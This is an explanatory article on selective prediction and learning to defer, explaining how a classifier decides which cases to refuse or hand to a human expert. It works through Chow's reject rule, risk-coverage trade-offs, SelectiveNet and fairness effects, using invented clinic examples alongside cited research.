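# Learning to Defer and Selective Prediction: How a Model Decides Which Cases to Leave to a Person

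## Who decides a case: the model, the person, or both

Selective prediction and learning to defer are machine learning methods that let a system answer some cases itself and leave the others to somebody else. A model trained on past examples normally returns an answer for every input, even those it handles badly. Selective prediction lets it return nothing when an error is likely. Learning to defer passes the case to a particular person, whose mistakes then count against the system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces the option of not answering to papers that Chow and Hellman published in 1970. Learning to defer got its name from *Predict Responsibly*, by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017).

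Organisations use these methods where cases are plentiful and experts are scarce. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and models, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) say that population screening for melanoma (a skin cancer) suits automation well, though they think the stakes still call for a dermatologist. Some screening programmes have already let AI sort their cases. Social platforms receive so many posts that it is hard for people to check them all, and *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a system in which an algorithm classifies each new post and chooses which ones human reviewers will look at. In fraud detection, a model often raises alerts and analysts review only those, a practice that *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) attributes to limited human capacity.

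No public dataset for learning to defer covered fraud, so Alves (2023), in *FiFAR*, generated one with 50 synthetic analysts of varied skill and bias. Doing well on this dataset does not show that a method would work at a real fraud desk.

### Sorting in advance, or checking afterwards

In machine-side allocation, the system chooses who decides each case before any person acts. For example, a clear scan goes out with the model's answer and no radiologist opens it, while a doubtful scan goes to a radiologist. In human-side override, the person sees the model's answer on every case and decides whether to follow it. Punzi and colleagues make the same distinction. In what they call human oversight, the machine makes a prediction and the person accepts it or replaces it with their own. In what they call learning to abstain, an "orchestrator" assigns each case to either the machine or the person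 to handle alone.

Under machine-side allocation, nobody checks the cases the model keeps, so a confident mistake there reaches the patient. In return, the organisation saves time because the expert has fewer cases to read. Under human-side override, a person reviews every case and can in principle catch any mistake, but has no fewer cases to read. Punzi and colleagues note that people are usually the bottleneck, so an overseer cannot realistically monitor every prediction. Overseers also misjudge the machine. Some distrust it after seeing it fail, however good it is overall, and others accept its answers uncritically.

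The European Union's AI Act requires a form of human-side override for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person overseeing such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and must stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

A person who can override a model may see its recommendation before or after forming their own view. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on decision support, distinguishes an AI-first workflow, where the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, from a human-first workflow, where the person makes a provisional decision before seeing it. In the studies it reviews, people working AI-first were faster and felt more confident, but asking for their own view first reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations.

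Many real designs mix sorting with checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) study yes/no decisions in which the designer can automate a case, give it to a person with the AI's assessment, or give it to a person without one. A hospital could therefore automate some scans and show the radiologist the model's assessment of the rest. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), by contrast, the person decides every case, and the system chooses only what information to show that person for each one.

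People can also decide which cases the model handles. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On buzzer questions, an agent could answer for its team without anyone checking the answer first, and players could control it only by muting it beforehand. On bonus questions, players gave their own guess, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. The buzzer questions are a kind of allocation in advance by people, and the bonus questions are human-first override.

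Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which scored more on average than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout. But 73% of the mutings came later than the best moment, often after the agent had already lost the team points. This is a strict standard, because Gor and colleagues identified the best moment with full knowledge of the questions and of what each agent would do. Still, deciding whether to let a model act before seeing what it will do is a separate skill, which a person may have to learn by watching the model fail.

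### Abstaining, deferring and advising

A model can do several things with a case besides simply giving the final answer, and people outside the field tend to confuse them.

When a model abstains, it gives no answer, and what happens next is either left out of the calculation or included as a fixed cost. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes a healthcare system built to withhold predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Its builders needed to know only that the model should not answer for these children, not who would see them or how good that doctor would be. Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons to abstain. One is unfamiliarity, as with these children. The other is ambiguity, where the case resembles many earlier ones, but either those had different outcomes or the model is of the wrong type to tell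 them apart.

To defer is to pass the case to a particular fallible expert, whose errors count toward the total loss. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on the amelanocytic kind, which lacks the usual pigment. A model trained to abstain would learn to abstain on anything that might be amelanocytic. But if the doctor who receives those cases is even worse at them, the model should answer. And if the doctor knows some illness especially well, the model should hand over cases of it even when its own doubts are mild. Madras and colleagues also prove that learning to defer reduces to abstaining with a fixed penalty if the expert's expected loss is the same on every case, so the two differ only when that loss varies.

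A model advises when it gives a person an answer or a number and leaves the decision to them. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a model that estimates the chance of retinal disease from an eye scan. If it estimates 0.1% for one patient and 30% for another, it would classify neither as diseased, since both figures are under one half. But a doctor would probably treat the two patients quite differently and might well order more tests for the second. The number is the useful part of the advice because a yes or no alone would not show this difference.

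Human-side override always involves advising. Machine-side allocation involves deferring, or abstaining if nobody has modelled the person at the other end.

### Classifier, rejector and confidence

The part of the system that predicts a label is the classifier. For a yes/no question there are two labels, and the classifier's job is to pick one. The part that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers is the rejector. Write x for whatever the model receives about a case (here, the image), f(x) for the classifier's label, and r(x) for the rejector's output, which is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the case goes to the expert. The expert may know things that the model does not receive, such as the patient's history or the result of another test. That is side information, z, and the expert's answer is h(x, z). Then:

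system's answer = f(x) if r(x) = 0, and h(x, z) if r(x) = 1.

The rejector receives only the image x, so it must predict whether the expert will do well before the expert has looked, and without the notes that may be why the expert does well. In plain abstention there is no expert h, and the second branch returns "no answer".

The simplest rejector compares the model's confidence with a threshold and hands over every case below it. Suppose half the scans in a set show disease. Before anyone looks at a given scan, the chance that it shows disease is 50%. The image changes that chance, perhaps to 98% or to 3%. This updated figure, the probability of a label given what the model can see of the case, is called the posterior probability because it comes after the evidence. It can't be observed directly, so the model estimates it, and the model's confidence is the estimated probability of the label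 it picks. If the model estimates the chance of "yes" as p, it answers "yes" when p is above one half and "no" when p is below, so its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. For example, a model that estimates a 3% chance of disease is 97% confident in "no".

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. In a calibrated system, Rudner and Toner write, eight out of ten retinal images given an 80% chance of disease are diseased. Checking this takes many cases, because a single patient either has the disease or does not, and one outcome cannot show whether "80%" was right. With a calibrated model, one can estimate accuracy on a batch of cases before seeing the results. Agarwal and colleagues use the fact that simply following a calibrated assessment p gives the right answer with probability max(p, 1 − p).

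Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If half the scans in a set show disease, a model that outputs 50% for every scan is perfectly calibrated but gives no way to sort them. An accurate model is not necessarily calibrated either. Rudner and Toner point out that training rewards accurate outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect an answer with a raw score of 99.9% to be safer than one with a score of 95%.

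### A thousand scans

In this invented example, a clinic must decide whether each of 1,000 scans shows a disease. Half of them do, and tossing a coin for each would get about 500 right. The clinic has one model and one expert, a radiologist who reads the scans. The scans fall into three groups.

| Group | Scans | Model's accuracy | Reader's accuracy | Model gets right | Reader gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
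| A: clear | 700 | 98% | 95% | 686 | 665 |
| B: faint | 200 | 80% | 90% | 160 | 180 |
| C: poor image quality | 100 | 60% | 55% | 60 | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 90.6% | 90% | 906 | 900 |

The model's confidence equals its accuracy in each group. It reports 98% confidence on every scan in group A, 80% on every scan in group B, and 60% on every scan in group C, so a rejector can tell the groups apart from the confidence alone. In real models, confidence is rarely this uniform or this well calibrated. The table also gives the reader's accuracy, which a real clinic would have to estimate from past readings.

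The model alone gets 906 scans right and the reader alone gets 900, but which of them is more accurate depends on the group. The model gets 21 more scans right than the reader on group A and 5 more on group C, while the reader gets 20 more right on group B. A manager who looked only at the totals might consider them equal, or have the model read every scan to save the reader's time, and would miss the reader's advantage on group B.

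If the clinic assigns each whole group of scans to either the model or the reader, there are eight possible assignments, including the two in which one of them takes every group. Each assignment has a coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, and a system accuracy, the accuracy of model and reader together over all 1,000 scans. Both can be calculated by adding entries in the table. The model is least confident on group C, which suggests deferring that group, but the reader does little better than chance on it. The best deferral rule therefore has to use the reader's results on each group as well as the model's. It may also have to account for reading time, since deferring group B takes 200 readings, which the clinic may not have time for.

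Human-side override is harder to work out. Suppose the reader judges all 1,000 scans, then sees the model's answers and picks a side wherever the two differ. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. How often they disagree depends on how many scans they both get wrong, which the table doesn't show. The model makes 94 mistakes and the reader 100, so if they never err on the same scan, they disagree 194 times. The reader would then finish with all 1,000 correct by always choosing the right side, or 806 by always choosing the wrong one.

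## Chow's rule: refusing to answer at a fixed price

The standard rule for when a model should abstain comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Bad printing and electrical noise make some characters hard to tell apart. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated each reading as a statistical decision, gave a weight to every outcome, including a refusal to read the character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. The resulting system had one channel for each character and another for rejection. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how errors fall as refusals rise. In this literature, "reject" and "refuse" mean abstain.

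### The rule for one case

Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1, and a refusal c, whatever the case. Write m for the highest posterior probability that any label has on the case at hand. If the model answers with that label, it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − m. Any less probable label would have a higher expected cost. Refusing costs c for certain. Answering is therefore cheaper when 1 − m is less than c, which gives Chow's rule:

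answer if m > 1 − c, and otherwise refuse.

At m = 1 − c the two options cost the same, so the model can take either. The total cost is a sum over cases, and the decision on one case does not change the cost of any other. Taking the lower-cost option each time therefore gives the lowest total of any rule that uses the same information. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states the rule for a fixed model and any measure of loss. The model should refuse when the expected loss on the case is at least c.

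The price c is the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs a clinic $2,000 and a refusal costs $300, then c is 0.15 and the model needs to be more than 85% sure to answer. If a correct answer also has a cost, one subtracts it from the other two costs before dividing, and a benefit counts as a negative cost. A refusal may mean further medical tests or passing a caller to a human agent, two examples given in *Learning with Rejection*.

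For a yes/no question, let p be the posterior probability of "yes". Chow's rule then has three branches:

- answer "yes" if p > 1 − c
- answer "no" if p < c
- refuse if p lies between c and 1 − c

At c = 0.15 the model refuses whenever p is between 0.15 and 0.85. This includes the eye patient with a 30% chance of retinal disease, whom a plain classifier would have marked as healthy. The band narrows as c rises and vanishes at c = 0.5, because guessing at random between two labels has an expected loss of only 0.5. With more than two labels, the highest posterior can be below 0.5, so a higher c can still make sense. For example, a classifier reading ten digits might give no digit a probability above 30%. Most work nevertheless keeps c below 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) do so in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, saying that it suits applications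 where the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes.

A missed disease usually costs more than a false alarm. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F and a refusal costs R, then for a scan with probability p of disease, answering "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and answering "no" has an expected cost of pM. Refusing has the lowest expected cost when p is between R/M and 1 − R/F, a band that exists only if R/M + R/F is less than 1. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 10 and a refusal 0.15, the band runs from 0.015 to 0.85. A scan with a 2% chance of disease falls inside it, because answering "no" has an expected cost of 0.2, so the clinic would have a person look at the scan even though the model is 98% sure it is healthy. A scan with a 98% chance of disease would still get an automatic "yes".

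### What each further refusal buys

If the model answered all 1,000 scans in the invented clinic, it would make 14 errors on the clear scans of group A, 40 on the faint scans of group B and 40 on the poor-quality scans of group C. At c = 0.15 the threshold is 85%, so the model answers group A, where it is 98% sure, and refuses groups B and C.

| Groups refused | Refusals | Errors left | Total cost at c = 0.15 |
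| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| C | 100 | 54 | 69 |
| B and C | 300 | 14 | 59 |
| A, B and C | 1,000 | 0 | 150 |

Refusing group C removes 40 errors with 100 refusals, or 0.4 errors per refusal. Refusing group B as well removes 0.2 errors per refusal, still more than the price of 0.15. Refusing group A would remove only 0.02 errors per refusal, which is below the price.

Chow's error-reject relation states this for any mix of cases. Suppose the price is t, and the clinic lowers it very slightly. The threshold 1 − t goes up a little, and the only cases newly refused are those whose highest posterior is about 1 − t. If the posteriors are exact, a fraction t of these answers would have been wrong, so refusing 100 of them removes 100t errors. Let E be the share of all cases that get a wrong answer and R(t) the share refused at price t. Then

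dE = −t dR.

On a graph of errors against refusals, the slope at any point equals the price t in size, and t is one minus the confidence threshold. The model first refuses the cases it is least sure of. On a yes/no question, refusing cases with confidence close to 50% removes nearly one error for every two refusals. At a threshold of 85%, removing one more error takes almost seven refusals, and at 98% it takes fifty. Each further refusal removes fewer errors because the model is more often right on the cases that remain.

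Raising the price by a small amount adds that amount to the cost of each refused case. The cases that switch from refusal to answer at that price cost the same either way, so switching them doesn't change the total. Adding up these small increases shows that the lowest achievable cost at price c is the area under R(t) between 0 and c. In the clinic, the model refuses every scan while t is below 0.02 and 30% of scans from there up to 0.15. The area is 0.02 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.059, or 59 per 1,000 scans, as in the table.

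We can therefore calculate the error rate from the refusals alone. A clinic could count how many new scans the model would refuse at each threshold and work out how many errors remain, without knowing any diagnoses. But this works only if the posteriors are exact. If errors are more common than calculated, the posteriors were wrong.

Chow's relation also applies outside character recognition. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, use it for an experimenter who must tell two similar quantum states apart. In one of their examples, the best measurement without refusals is wrong about 31% of the time. With refusals at a price of 0.3, the best procedure refuses about 72% of the time and is wrong 4% of the time. Once the price of the refusals is included, the expected cost falls only from 0.31 to 0.26. Combes and Ferrie also point out that if refusals are free,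 the experimenter may as well refuse every time and not run the experiment.

The error rate of real character readers also falls as they refuse more cases. More than 25 organisations submitted answers and confidence scores for a test of handwritten digits at a conference on census forms. Geist and Wilkinson, in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, fitted a simple curve to the results, and it matched very well for refusal rates up to 15%. They concluded that the curve corresponds to an inefficient way of choosing which cases to refuse. Chow's curve gives the lowest possible error rate at each refusal rate, and a machine with imperfect confidence scores removes fewer errors for the same number of refusals.

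### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow assumed that the character style and noise statistics were known. A model that learns from examples has only estimates of the posterior probabilities. Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that errors in these estimates can stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class.

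An invented example shows why separate thresholds for each answer can help. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence in "disease", and right 90% of the time when it reports 80% confidence in "no disease". Take 100 scans of each kind, and count each error as 1 and each refusal as c = 0.15. A single threshold of 85% keeps the "disease" answers, 20 of which are wrong, and refuses the "no disease" scans, which adds 15, for a total of 35. Answering all 200 scans would give a total of only 30, so refusing did harm in this case. With thresholds of 95% for "disease" and 75% for "no disease", the model refuses the "disease" scans instead, and the total is 25.

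Hendrickx and colleagues extend the idea by using separate thresholds for different regions of the data, since a model's confidence may be more reliable in some regions than in others. Setting more thresholds requires more data. The alternative is to correct the confidence scores first and keep one threshold.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, sets the thresholds from results on labelled cases, without treating the score as a probability. The method uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a medical test, this curve plots the share of sick patients who score above a threshold against the share of healthy patients who do, as the threshold moves down the model's score. The slope at a given score shows how much more common that score is among the sick than among the healthy. Multiplying the slope by the ratio of sick to healthy patients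 gives the odds that a patient with this score is sick. Costs determine the odds at which the answer should change from "no" to refusal and from refusal to "yes". Tortorella converts these odds into two slopes and finds where lines with those slopes touch the curve's convex hull, an outline that bridges any dents in the curve.

He tested this on 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes, with a small neural network and seven sets of costs. Refusing helped in only three. In the other four, the costs of mistakes were low relative to the benefits of a correct diagnosis, which a refusal gives up. In one of the three, a miss cost 100, a false alarm 50 and a refusal 12.5, while a correct "diabetes" earned 50 and a correct "healthy" 25. If the posteriors were exact, the refusal band under these costs would be between 0.30 and 0.375. The ROC curve gave a band between 0.20 and 0.25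 instead, so thresholds calculated from the costs alone would have missed it. Refusing raised the average benefit per patient on the test set from 9.2 to 16.1, but the thresholds are rough because the curve came from only part of the 154 or so women held out of training. When errors cost the most, the method refused 70% of the diabetic women and 57% of the healthy ones, which leaves a lot of work for whoever sees them next.

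Tortorella's rule and Chow's are equivalent when the posteriors are exact, a connection made in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005), but not when they are estimated. In that case, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer Tortorella's. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also cites studies in which ROC-based rules did better on real data.

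Both rules need somebody to state the costs. Guan and colleagues avoid this by capping the share of refusals in each class separately. On a dataset of abalone (a shellfish) with 335 positive cases and 3,842 negative ones, their method refused 28% of the positives. An earlier method that capped only total refusals, at 30%, and counted both kinds of error equally refused 73%. When a missed positive counted double, the earlier method's share fell to 42%, so part of the gap came from the choice of costs. Even so, a method can meet an overall limit while nearly all its refusals fall on a rare class. When every class counts equally in the score, an error on a rare class weighs more, and *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* proves that the best rule for this measure differs in form from Chow's.

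Applying Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. When c is 0.2, Charoenphakdee and colleagues note, the model should answer "yes" whether the probability p of "yes" is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The model only needs to determine whether p is above or below each of the two thresholds, c and 1 − c. The researchers do this with two ordinary classifiers that weigh errors differently. If the penalty is a for a false alarm and 1 − a for a miss, the best classifier predicts "yes" exactly when p is above a, so they train one with a = c and another with a = 1 − c. The system answers when the two agree and refuses when only the first predicts "yes". With more than two labels, one classifier per label is enough, each trained to predict its label only when that label's probability is above 1 − c. If no classifier predicts its label, the system refuses.

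The drawback is that training depends on c, so a clinic that changes c needs new classifiers. With good probability estimates, it would only need to move a threshold. Two classifiers trained separately can also contradict each other, with the strict one answering "yes" to a case where the lenient one answers "no". *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2010) prevents this by duplicating every training example, adding a feature that marks which copy it is, and weighting errors differently in the two copies. A single classifier trained on the doubled data then produces both boundaries, which never cross.

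### One price for every case

Better estimates of the model's probabilities don't help set c, the cost of a refusal. Some organisations know how many refusals they can handle, or how many errors they can accept, better than they know what a refusal costs, and they can set a target rate instead of c. A fixed c also assumes that a refusal costs the same in every case. Hendrickx and colleagues say that this cost may vary, though the literature typically holds it constant.

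Chow's rule assumes the same loss for every refusal, which is wrong if the refused scans go to the clinic's radiologist. At c = 0.15, the rule counts refusing group C as 15 errors, but the radiologist makes 45 errors on that group, compared with the model's 40.

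## Selective classification and the risk-coverage trade-off

Selective classification replaces Chow's penalty for refusing a case with a limit, either on how many cases the model refuses or on how often its answers are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes this approach because penalties can be hard to set, for example when a self-driving system hands control back to the driver.

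### Two rates and one curve

The rejector's output r(x) is 0 when the model keeps a case. Over many cases,

coverage = P(r(x) = 0)

selective risk = P(f(x) is wrong and r(x) = 0) / coverage.

The numerator of selective risk is the E of Chow's error-reject relation, the share of all cases that get a wrong answer. Dividing E by coverage gives errors per answer instead of errors per case received. Refusing more cases can never raise E, but it raises selective risk whenever the newly refused cases have a lower error rate than the model's answers had before the refusal.

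In the invented clinic, a model that answers only the clear scans of group A makes 14 errors in 700 answers, so its selective risk is 2.0% at 70% coverage. Adding the faint scans of group B gives 54 errors in 900 answers, or 6.0% at 90% coverage. Answering everything gives 9.4% at 100% coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here it is flat at 2.0% up to 70% coverage, because the model reports the same confidence on every clear scan and cannot pick out the safest ones, and it rises after that. To reach a coverage between these points, the clinic can have the model answer a random part of a group. For example, answering all of group A and half of group B gives 34 errors in 800 answers, or 4.25% at 80% coverage.

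Setting a deferral penalty, a risk target or a coverage target determines a point on the risk-coverage curve. Chow's rule gives 70% coverage for any penalty between 0.02 and 0.2, and 90% for any penalty between 0.2 and 0.4. If the clinic wants the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 5%, the model answers group A and 140 of the faint scans, making 42 errors in 840 answers. If the clinic wants the lowest risk with a coverage of at least 85%, the model answers group A and 150 of the faint scans, and the risk is 5.2%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that could set the coverage according to how many loan applications its staff can review, or set the error rate and find out how many staff it needs.

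A 5% risk target is much looser than a price of 0.05 per refusal. At that price, Chow's rule would refuse every faint scan, because the model is wrong on one in five of them. The risk target lets 140 of them through because the clear scans bring the average error rate down. If the model made 7 errors on the clear scans instead of 14, the same target would let 186 faint scans through. So a clinic with a risk target can respond to a better model by automating more of the cases that the model handles badly. The risk-target problem is also harder to solve than Chow's. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), earlier work had solved it only in special instances, even for a known distribution of cases.

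Changing the penalty for refusing moves the system along the curve, so setting a penalty can replace setting a limit on refusals. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that write long solutions to mathematics problems and can stop partway. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed amount in between, which corresponds to 1 − c in Chow's terms. The model stops when its estimated chance of ending with a correct answer drops below that amount. On olympiad problems, a small model that solved 16% of the full set got 64% of its answers right when it answered only a tenth of the problems, while baseline methods reached 34%.

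### Refusing enough never to be wrong

A model that declines every case makes no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked whether a model can be guaranteed to make no errors and still answer a useful share of cases, which they call perfect learning. Their setting is noise-free, meaning that one of the learner's candidate rules labels every case correctly.

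The learner discards every candidate rule that gets a training example wrong, then answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree. The true rule always remains, so an answer they all share must be right. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood marker is above some unknown cutoff. If the highest healthy reading in the training data is 4.1 and the lowest diseased reading is 4.3, every cutoff between them fits the data. The learner answers "healthy" up to 4.1 and "diseased" from 4.3, and declines to answer in between, a gap that more patients would narrow.

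El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with zero risk can answer more cases. Suppose a rival strategy answers a case on which two surviving candidates disagree. Either candidate could be the true rule, and if it is the one that disagrees with the rival, the rival has made an error. They also proved how much this strategy answers when the number of candidates is finite. With N candidates and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

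coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 10 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the model answers at least 99% of cases and is never wrong.

If the set of candidate rules is infinite, there may be no coverage guarantee. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's counterexample, the candidate rules are straight lines and all the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many points the learner has seen, a line can still separate a new point from the others on its arc. Two lines that fit the data therefore disagree about the new point and the learner has to refuse it, so coverage is zero for any amount of data. A learner using straight lines does get a coverage guarantee if the cases come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

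The noise-free assumption rarely holds for data such as medical scans, since two patients with nearly identical images can have different diagnoses. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops this assumption and aims only to match the best candidate rule on the cases the model accepts. Its strategy abstains on enough cases to do this, and it abstains on a smaller share as data accumulate. Running the strategy exactly is computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximation.

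### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure from 2017 gives up certainty, but works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The user supplies both, along with a set of m labelled cases that played no part in training, a target risk, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure then searches for a threshold:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and try the middle case's confidence as the threshold.
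2. Count the n cases at or above the threshold and the k of them that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate, as below.
4. If b is under the target, try a lower threshold, which raises coverage. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / s,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and s is the number of steps in the search, log₂ m rounded up. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer in n answers if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by s allows for the fact that the procedure checks s thresholds and could be unlucky on any of them. The output is a threshold with its bound, and the true selective risk exceeds the bound with probability less than δ.

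Suppose the clinic uses its 1,000 scans as the held-out set, with a target of 5% and δ = 0.001. The search takes 10 steps, so each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.0001. The middle scan belongs to group A, and a threshold of 98% keeps 700 scans with 14 errors. The observed risk is 2.0%, but the bound b is about 4.8%, just under the target. A threshold of 80% also accepts group B and fails, because the observed risk is 6.0%. The clinic gets 70% coverage, although it could have had 84% if it had known the error rates exactly. With ten times as many held-out scans in the same proportions, b for group A would fall to about 2.7%.

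Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified about 93.5% of them correctly. They set the threshold on about 5,000 photographs and tested it on another 5,000. With a 1% target and δ = 0.001, the network answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, coverage was only 21% with a 2% target.

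The guarantee does not require calibrated confidence scores, since the search uses only their order. A poor order mostly lowers coverage. Pugnana and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 ways of scoring confidence, and at their strictest target the best method answered 56% of cases on average, 40 percentage points more than the worst. The guarantee does require the held-out and future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. With a 10% target, for instance, the clinic's search would also accept group B, with a bound of about 9.5%. If a new portable scanner then produced 500 faint scans and 400 clear ones, the same model with the same threshold would make 108 errors in 900 answers, or 12%.

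### Training the model to abstain

Applying a threshold to a trained classifier leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that a network can gain by training for the cases it will keep, much as a student who can skip half the questions on an exam can study only the easiest topics. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits SelectiveNet as the first work to change a network's architecture specifically for selective classification.

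SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. One predicts the label, one decides whether to answer, and the last is a second label predictor that exists only for training. The user picks a target coverage c, and training minimises

½ × [selective loss + λ max(0, c − coverage)²] + ½ × [ordinary loss of the extra predictor],

where selective loss is the average loss on the answered cases, and λ, set to 32, penalises the network for answering too few. Without the extra predictor, the network would settle early on a subset of the training cases, before it had learned useful features, and overfit to that subset.

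On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet at first answered 77.3% of test photographs, above its coverage target of 70%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by resetting the threshold on held-out photographs, which needs no labels. They also compared SelectiveNet with softmax response, which uses the largest probability in a network's final layer as its confidence. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's selective risk was 0.32%, against 0.42% for softmax response. At 95% coverage, it was 4.16% against 4.55%. On photographs of house numbers at 95% coverage, the two methods had nearly the same risk (1.40% and 1.39%).

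Training each network for a specific coverage may not explain these gains. A SelectiveNet trained for 90% coverage, with its threshold reset to 80%, had a risk of 0.79%, while the one trained for 80% had 0.86%. The difference is within the noise, but it gives no sign that training for the target coverage helped. At 70%, though, the network trained for 90% did worse than the one trained for 70%, with a risk of 0.51%. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) attributes the success of such methods to a classifier that generalises better, rather than to the selection head, and recommends selecting cases using the classifier's own scores.

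Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables and seven coverage targets from 70% to 99%. They measured each method's selective error relative to always guessing the most common class. On yes/no tasks at 70% coverage, softmax response scored 0.363 and an average of softmax responses over several networks scored 0.365. The average ranked first at every coverage, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. SelectiveNet may have been at some disadvantage because the benchmark tuned it at only three of the seven coverages. Even so, an organisation with a trained classifier has little reason to build a special network before trying a threshold.

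### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often compare methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. A lower area is better. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare systems that withhold doubtful image captions.

The area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.030 for the clinic's model. It is also 0.030 for a second model that is wrong on 3% of scans and has random confidence scores, because that model's risk is 3% at every coverage. If the clinic answers all of its 1,000 scans automatically, the first model makes 94 errors and the second makes 30. If the clinic can send 30% of the scans to a radiologist, the first model's risk is 2% and the second's is still 3%. The area doesn't show which model is better for the clinic because it gives equal weight to every coverage,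 including 10% or 20%, where the clinic would never operate. It also mixes how good the classifier is with how well its confidence scores sort the cases. A clinic that knows its radiologists' hours is better off comparing the models' risks at the coverage it will use.

### Which patients get the errors

The risk-coverage curve and the area under it are both averages over all cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2021) found that abstaining can raise a model's average accuracy while leaving some groups worse off. For example, a hypothetical model might learn to detect collapsed lungs from scans in which patients with the condition usually had a chest tube as part of their treatment. On one surgical ward, many patients have a tube for other reasons. When the tube is easy to see, the model is confident and often wrong. When the tube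 is hard to see, the model relies on the lung itself and is less confident but more accurate. Abstaining on the least confident cases would therefore lower the model's accuracy on that ward.

| Patients | Confident answers (errors) | Doubtful answers (errors) | Error rate with no refusals | Error rate with doubtful scans refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other wards | 700 (7) | 200 (40) | 5.2% | 1.0% |
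| Surgical ward | 50 (20) | 50 (10) | 30% | 40% |
| All | 750 (27) | 250 (50) | 7.7% | 3.6% |

Refusing the doubtful scans cuts the model's overall error rate by more than half. On the surgical ward, though, the model refuses the scans it reads better and answers the ones it reads worse. Half of the ward's patients now have their scans read by someone else, and the other half face a higher error rate than before.

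A model can also refuse cases with the rarer outcome more often than other cases, as happened on the abalone data. On seven yes/no datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases, Pugnana and colleagues divided that class's share among answered cases by its share overall. A ratio of 1 means that the model refuses both classes at the same rate. At 70% coverage the ratio was under 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods, and SelectiveNet had the lowest, at 0.375. If 20% of patients were sick, a ratio of 0.375 would mean that only 7.5% of the patients the model answered for were sick. The two methods that kept the ratio near 1 select cases to preserve the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. A screening clinic might accept a low ratio because more of the sick patients would go to a radiologist, but a low error rate on the answered scans would then come mostly from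 healthy people.

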